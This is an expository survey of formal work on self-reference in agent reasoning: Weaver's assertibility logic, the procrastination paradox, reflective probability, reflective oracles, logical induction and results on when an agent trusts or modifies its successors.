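Weaver (2017) argues in *The liar paradox is a real problem* that calling the liar sentence L meaningless, as many people would like to, does not block the paradox. If L is meaningless, then it is not true, so "L is not true" is correct. But L is the same claim about the same sentence, with a longer description in place of the name "L". Replacing a name with a description of the same thing should not turn a true sentence into nonsense, just as "17 is prime" stays true when we replace "17" with "15 + 2".

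Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, leaves open whether L is meaningful. The system keeps capture for meaningful sentences and has release as a rule of inference. Its other main principles are:

- A compound sentence is meaningful if and only if all its parts are.
- Whatever is assertible is meaningful.
- If A is meaningful, then "A is true if and only if A" is assertible.
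- If A is not meaningful, then "A is not true" is assertible.
- If A is meaningful, then exchanging two names for A makes no difference.

The system does not assert the T-scheme for every sentence, because an instance with a meaningless part would itself be meaningless. Grounded sentences are meaningful, and all claims about assertibility are grounded here, so Z is meaningful. The system can prove the following for L.

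1. Suppose L is meaningful. Then "L is true if and only if L" is assertible. Since L is the sentence "L is not true", a contradiction is assertible, and so is 0 = 1.
2. Suppose L is not meaningful. Then "L is not true" is assertible. This is L, so L is assertible and therefore meaningful, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So it is not the case that L is not meaningful.

Weaver calls claims like "L is meaningful" anomalous because the system refutes their negations, yet 0 = 1 is assertible if they hold. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver argues that we must settle whether L is meaningful before we can make sense of asking whether it is true.

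The obvious revenge sentence is "if this sentence is meaningful, then it is not true". The system can express it, and similar reasoning shows that its meaningfulness is anomalous too. Weaver proved that the system remains consistent whatever self-referential sentences one adds in its language. Beall's general revenge argument requires a classification that covers every sentence, but this system does not prove "L is meaningful or L is not meaningful", and adding that claim would make 0 = 1 assertible.

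Weaver traces revenge to the way truth can always be extended. Given a truth predicate for any definite collection of sentences, we can form a liar sentence outside the collection, enlarge the collection to include it, and repeat the process without end. Michael Dummett held that intuitionistic logic is the right logic for notions that can always be extended in this way.

The system is propositional, so it has no "every" or "some". For each of its theorems, it proves that the theorem is assertible and true, but it cannot express the general claim that all of them are. An agent therefore cannot use it to endorse everything a successor might conclude. *Truth and meaningfulness* gives axioms with quantifiers, and Weaver reports a consistency proof for this way of reasoning in the book *Constructive Countablism* (2025).

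### Is this self-trust?

The box rule changes what the agent may do but gives it no new arithmetical knowledge. Weaver points out that any model of S becomes a model of S□ if we count every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. Therefore S□ proves no arithmetical sentence that S does not already prove, and its axioms do not distinguish assertibility from a predicate that applies to everything. Weaver (2011), in *Reasoning about constructive concepts*, admits that a system with similar axioms, designed for reasoning about concepts, is very weak.

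The rule is safe because of Weaver's theorem about false arithmetical sentences, which assumes that S is sound. The designer therefore trusts S and lets the agent act on a claim that the agent still cannot derive. In MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver presents the rule as a stipulation that proving "A is assertible" is good enough. This changes what the agent may act on more than it gives the agent trust in itself. The agent does gain the ability to state in one sentence that all its theorems have a warrant, but the axioms do not settle whether a warrant is a good enough reason to act.

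### Can assertibility license endless postponement?

The answer depends on how the designer words the duty. Suppose S is sound and each state presses the button unless it proves either the claim "some later state presses" or that this claim is assertible. The claim is arithmetical, so by Weaver's theorem, if a state waits, a later state will press, and the agent keeps its duty.

Now suppose the designer replaces "true" with "assertible" in the circular definition:

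Kept(n) ↔ the agent presses the button in state n or "Kept(n+1)" is assertible.

Let Q be "Kept(n) for every n". If Q is assertible, then each "Kept(n+1)" is assertible, so Kept(n) holds for every n, which is Q. S□ can therefore prove "if Q is assertible, then Q". The proof of Löb's theorem also works for assertibility, because it needs only capture and the axiom for "if". So S□ proves Q, even if the agent never presses. Weaver's theorem does not prevent this, because Q is not an arithmetical sentence. The same argument is welcome for "Acceptable", because it shows that if S□ proves that every state is harmless, it also proves that every state is acceptable. But a designer who wants the button pressed should use the plain wording, "the agent presses in some state".

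The box rule alone does not let an agent approve successors that act on their own. For these, Weaver suggests in the interview counting how many times "is assertible" occurs. An agent that accepts "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... the goal is achieved" with nine occurrences can approve a successor that requires eight. If the successor proves the version with eight, that version is assertible, so the agent has the version with nine. Each later successor requires one fewer occurrence than the one before, so the line of successors eventually ends.

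For an endless line of successors, the 2013 paper starts with an unspecified number κ₁ of occurrences, which must be larger than every ordinary finite number. Each successor requires one fewer, and all of them use the same system. But Weaver's theorem about false sentences covers only ordinary finite numbers of occurrences, so it no longer guarantees that the goal will be achieved. The argument for approving a successor does not depend on the goal either, and activating another agent counts as an action. Every agent could therefore have a licence to activate the next one, and none would ever press the button. Weaver mentions this worry in the interview, along with the theorem that such endless lines require nonstandard reasoning. A post on a related proposal, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, adds that Weaver's agents mistakenly believe the line will end, because they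 take κ₁ to be an ordinary finite number.

These licences also break the box rule, since each agent accepts a particular number of occurrences but no larger number. Weaver suggests that transfinite degrees of assertibility could reconcile the licences with the rule, but does not develop the idea. It therefore remains open whether an agent could follow the box rule, approve an endless line of acting successors and still be sure that one of them will press.

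## Can probabilities take the place of truth-value gaps?

An agent could give the liar sentence a probability, such as one half, instead of leaving it without a truth value. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* (2013) points out that a three-valued theory leaves many useful sentences undefined as well as the paradoxical ones, whereas probabilities keep some information about them. But an agent that can describe its own probabilities can also form new liar sentences, such as "the probability of this sentence is below one half".

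### Almost certain of one's own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to handle such sentences. They worked on it at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Their agent gives every sentence A a probability P(A). The probabilities are coherent, which means one can assign weights to the models of the agent's theory so that P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. Theorems therefore have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. The language also contains a symbol for P, so the agent can reason about its own probabilities.

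Ideally, the probability P(A) that an agent assigns to a sentence A would lie strictly between a and b if and only if the agent was certain that it did. But no P can satisfy this principle for every sentence. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that is equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 1". If P(λ) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore of λ, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were 1, the agent would be certain that P(λ) is less than 1, so by the principle P(λ) would be less than 1.

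Christiano and his co-authors keep one half of the principle. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Let ρ be a sentence equivalent to "P(ρ) is below one half".

1. Suppose P(ρ) is above one half. Then the agent is certain that it is, and so certain that ρ is false. This makes P(ρ) equal to 0, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(ρ) is below one half. Then the agent is certain that it is, and so certain of ρ. This makes P(ρ) equal to 1, which is again a contradiction.
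3. So P(ρ) is exactly one half.

The agent is certain that P(ρ) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, but it is not certain that P(ρ) is exactly one half. It gives a probability of one half to P(ρ) being very slightly lower, since ρ is the statement that P(ρ) is below one half. If the principle used "at most" and "at least" instead of strict inequalities, the agent would be certain that P(ρ) is exactly one half. It would then be certain that ρ is false, and the contradiction would return.

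The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It pairs each coherent assignment of probabilities with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true strict inequality about the first. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set. Unlike Kripke's construction, this proof does not build the fixed point in stages, and it gives no method for computing the probabilities. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky therefore warned that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would take a computable version and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself.

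The principle also makes the agent certain of a falsehood about itself. P(λ) must be 1, because any lower value would make the agent certain of λ. Since λ is equivalent to the claim that P(λ) is less than 1, the agent is certain of that claim, which is false. It is also certain that P(λ) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* draws a stronger conclusion for weights that are countably additive. With such weights, an agent that is certain of each claim in an infinite list is also certain of the whole list. The agent is then certain that P(λ) is below 1 by less than every ordinary positive fraction. No ordinary number can be that close to 1 without equalling it, so the agent gives probability 0 to all the theories in which the whole numbers and its own probabilities are ordinary. Weights that are only finitely additive avoid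 this result and can still satisfy a version of the reflection principle.

### Stating the principle as an axiom

The agent wants to know that its design obeys the reflection principle before it trusts a successor of the same design. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports that the agent must give probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. This is because, if the claim is true, then P(λ) is 1, so the sentence λ is false. The agent can follow this argument and is certain of λ, so it must be certain that the claim is false.

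Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, study what an agent can assume about its own probabilities. Their basic theory, RKf, adds to arithmetic the usual laws of probability for finitely many cases and a rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. RKf is consistent and holds in the ordinary numbers. But it becomes inconsistent if we add the introspection principle "if P(A) = 1, then P('P(A) = 1') = 1":

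1. Suppose P(λ) = 1. By the new principle, the agent is certain that P(λ) = 1.
2. This amounts to being certain that λ is false, so P(λ) = 0, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So P(λ) is less than 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ.
4. By the rule about theorems, P(λ) = 1. This contradicts step 3.

This argument is close to Thomason's paradox about belief. Step 4 applies the rule to a sentence whose proof uses the introspection principle, so the argument works only if the principle is an axiom. The argument leaves open whether the principle could be true of an agent that does not assume it. The converse principle, "if the agent is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A", is safe to add.

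The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent should assign A the probability a now, given that it will later assign A the probability a. This looks like the principle an agent needs to trust its successor. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the version about the agent's current probabilities is inconsistent with RKf. The agent cannot assign λ the probability 1 given that P(λ) = 1, because under that condition λ is false. The version about later probabilities also fails if the agent's probabilities do not change in the meantime.

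The agent also cannot prove that all its theorems have probability 1. The laws of probability give 0 = 1 probability 0, so such a proof would show that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and the agent would have proved its own consistency. Weaver's system can prove that all its theorems are assertible only because it leaves open whether 0 = 1 is assertible.

Adding countable additivity makes the theory omega-inconsistent, by an argument like McGee's about the theory FS. Its purely mathematical theorems are still true, but Cieśliński and colleagues consider omega-inconsistency almost as bad as inconsistency.

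Another option is to let the probabilities themselves have gaps. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) extends Kripke's construction to probability. A sentence may then have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore argues that one should use a truth predicate to state principles about probability, as Stern had argued for principles about necessity.

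### A truth predicate for pairs of conditions

A predicate can also avoid paradox by applying only to certain sentences. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) introduces a function θ that takes two sentences and returns a number from 0 to 1. The sentences may mention θ, but they must exclude each other, and each must be open. A sentence is open if, whenever it is true, it stays true under small enough changes to θ's values. "This value is below one half" is open, because a value below one half can increase slightly and still be below one half. "This value is exactly one half" is not open, because any change to the value makes it false.

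For a suitable pair, θ(A, B) is 0 if A is true and 1 if B is true. If neither is true, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose A is "θ(A, B) is above one half" and B is "θ(A, B) is below one half". If the value were above one half, A would be true, so the value would have to be 0. If it were below one half, B would be true, so the value would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the value must be exactly one half. Then A and B are both false, and the rule allows any value. If B were "θ(A, B) is at most one half", no value would work, but this condition is not open.

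Beall's general revenge proof requires a classification that is exclusive and exhaustive. The possible functions θ form a connected space, so two mutually exclusive open conditions cannot cover all of them unless one condition does so alone. Requiring the conditions to be open therefore allows some θ to satisfy neither condition, much as Kripke's theory allows truth-value gaps.

If A does not mention θ, then θ(not A, A) is 1 exactly when A is true, so θ gives a full truth predicate for such sentences. For other pairs (A, B), a value of 1 shows only that A is not true, and B may not be true either. The proof that θ exists again uses Kakutani's theorem.

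### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. A machine M is a program that can flip coins and, with probability 1, outputs either 0 or 1. The query (M, p) is the question of whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.

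| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| above p | 1 |
| below p | 0 |
| exactly p | 0 or 1, possibly at random |

Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle must always answer 1, so q is 1 and the machine never outputs 1. If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle must always answer 0, so the machine always outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is one half, and the oracle's answer and the machine's output are each equivalent to a fair coin flip.

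The random answer does the work of a gap because the rules require no particular answer in this case. But an agent that consults the oracle always gets an answer, whereas a gap gives it nothing to act on. To choose between two actions whose expected utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent can use a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

This value is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1. The oracle can give either answer only when the two actions are equally good, and then either choice is fine.

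The agent can evaluate an action even if its consequences depend on a successor that uses the same oracle, so it does not have to choose a weaker successor. The same method works for agents that play games against each other. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins otherwise. The oracle makes each player choose heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

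### Can a program stand in for the oracle?

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends reflective oracles to machines that may never halt, and proves that some of these oracles are limit-computable. A program can therefore produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is.

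No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of each of the oracle's answers to within one third. A machine could run this program to determine how the oracle would answer a query about the machine itself, and then output the opposite. Because the machine uses no randomness, the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty. An estimate to within one third is enough to tell a probability of 0 from a probability of 1, so the oracle's prediction would always be wrong.

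A designer may not need the whole oracle. If the machines make a limited number of calls, using only queries from a fixed finite list, suitable answers correspond to the Nash equilibria of a finite game. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that any method for finding such equilibria will also find the answers.

Researchers also use reflective oracles to describe ideal predictors. A predictor usually has to be more powerful than anything it predicts, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain equally powerful predictors. Leike and colleagues remove this restriction with a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class.

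*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. These agents can predict one another consistently. Each treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a discussion of the 2014 post, Fallenstein had noted that the agents planned in that post would defect because they consider only what their actions cause.

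Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. No hypothesis in that class ever outperforms it by more than a fixed factor. The predictor can also learn rules that cover only part of what it observes. For example, it can learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, though the odd-numbered bits may follow no computable pattern. Similarly, an agent that can't predict warnings could still learn that its successors always shut down after one.

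### Certain of a press that never comes

Agents with a reflective oracle can still postpone a duty forever, like the proof-based agents in the procrastination paradox. Suppose each state of an agent presses a button unless the oracle indicates that a later state is certain to press it. So that the agent can query the oracle about later states, the designer defines a machine Bₙ for each state n, which outputs 1 if state n presses or Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1. Bₙ uses the oracle to imitate Bₙ₊₁ instead of running it, so it always halts. This is the circular definition of "Kept(n)", with the oracle in place of "true".

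1. Suppose some Bₙ outputs 1 with a probability below 1. Bₙ is at least as likely to output 1 as Bₙ₊₁, so the probability for Bₙ₊₁ is also below 1.
2. The oracle must then tell state n that a later press is not certain, so state n presses.
3. But if state n presses, Bₙ outputs 1 with certainty. This contradicts the supposition.
4. So every Bₙ outputs 1 with certainty.
5. When a state asks whether this probability reaches 1, the probability is exactly at the boundary, so the oracle can give either answer. It can tell every state to wait, and then no state ever presses.

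In every state the agent is then certain of a press that never happens. The oracle's freedom at the boundary was harmless when the oracle only had to choose between equally good actions. Here waiting only seems as good as pressing, because the agent's certainty in each state depends on its certainty in the next, never on an actual press. Christiano's logic has a similar problem, even when "some later state presses" has its ordinary meaning.

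A proposed remedy is to require the agent's utility to be continuous, so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference to it. The agent could then estimate a plan's value as accurately as it likes from finitely many states, and its beliefs about the infinitely many later states would hardly matter. One would still have to prove that such agents choose well. Like discounting, the condition also changes what the agent cares about. It excludes the original duty to "press at some time", because pressing in state 1,000,000 fulfils that duty completely and never pressing fails it completely.

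### Logical induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes probabilities that a program can compute and improve as it runs for longer. Each day, the program publishes prices for sentences. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor exists for any process that lists the theorems of a theory.

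A logical inductor learns about its own probabilities. This holds for any list of sentences A₁, A₂ and so on that a program can generate efficiently. If the probability of Aₙ on day n lies inside a given interval by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain on day n that it lies inside. If the probability lies outside by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain that it lies outside. The margins and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as n grows. The inductor therefore satisfies both halves of the principle that Christiano and his co-authors had to split, but only approximately.

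Suppose sentence n is "on day n, the probability of this sentence is below 0.8". The inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to someone whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The person's belief settles so close to 80% that they cannot tell whether the scanner will show it above or below 80%.

An agent also wants to trust its later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor expects these, on average, to equal its present ones, but that is not enough for trust. An agent might give A a probability of one half today and expect to be certain of A tomorrow if and only if A is false. It would expect no change on average but have no reason to trust its later self.

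The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give A a probability above p, it now gives A a probability of at least about p. The exact version fails for "my later probability for this sentence is below p", because that sentence is false whenever the later probability is above p. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, which gives values near p partial weight instead of counting every value above p fully and all others not at all. The inductor then knows too little about its later probability to exploit the paradox.

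These theorems describe what happens in the limit and guarantee nothing about any particular day, which is a serious drawback for an agent that has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast the probabilities improve are poor. An agent that must decide on day 10 whether to hand over to a successor might be badly wrong, and if the successor is harmful, learning the truth later may not help. The inductor also only forms beliefs and does not choose actions.

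The inductor's behaviour is more encouraging on endless postponement. Suppose the agent never presses the button, but its theory cannot prove this. The probability of "the agent presses in some state" then stays above 0 forever. But for any time limit that a program can compute from the day's number, the inductor learns to give almost no probability to a press within that limit. An agent that judges its plans by such deadlines would eventually stop expecting the press. Similarly, the inductor learns to give almost no probability to its theory producing a contradiction within any such limit, although it never becomes certain that the theory is consistent.

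### When does an agent keep its own design?

An agent that maximises expected utility only has to compare the results it expects from keeping its successor as it is and from changing it. It does not need to prove that the successor is sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent as trusting a later state if the agent would not prefer to modify that state. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

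Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. One version chooses a policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation. If the utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification leads to the same behaviour. But it makes all its choices at once, so no state has to trust another.

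The other version chooses each response separately, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the choice in between. The agent knows whether it is the first or the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, so it might want to change itself into an agent that chooses whole policies. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five assumptions hold:

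| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the response to just one other observation and does not force further modifications. |
| Fairness | Modifying a successor is worth the same as only pretending to, if the successor would act in the modified way anyway. |
| Faith in the best choice | The agent expects at least as much from "the successor takes the best action, whatever it is" as from the best action it can name. |
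| Coordination | The agent is certain that the action its successor judges best is also the best one in combination with its own best action that modifies nothing. |
| Self-knowledge | The agent is certain that its successor chooses by the same rule. |

The proof compares a modification with leaving the successor alone.

1. By fairness, the modification is worth the same as an ordinary action now combined with the forced action later.
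2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair of actions.
3. By faith in the best choice, the agent expects at least as much if the successor takes its part of the best pair, whatever that is.
4. By coordination and self-knowledge, the agent is certain that the successor will do this without any modification.

The agent only has to predict how its successor will choose, not what it will do. But the assumption of faith requires the agent to estimate the value of that choice very accurately. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent between keeping and changing its design, and the result applies equally to a design with a bad standard.

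The proof also lets the agent reason freely about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's framework to avoid them, but no program can implement it. They consider logical induction more realistic. However, an updateless agent bases its later choices on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.
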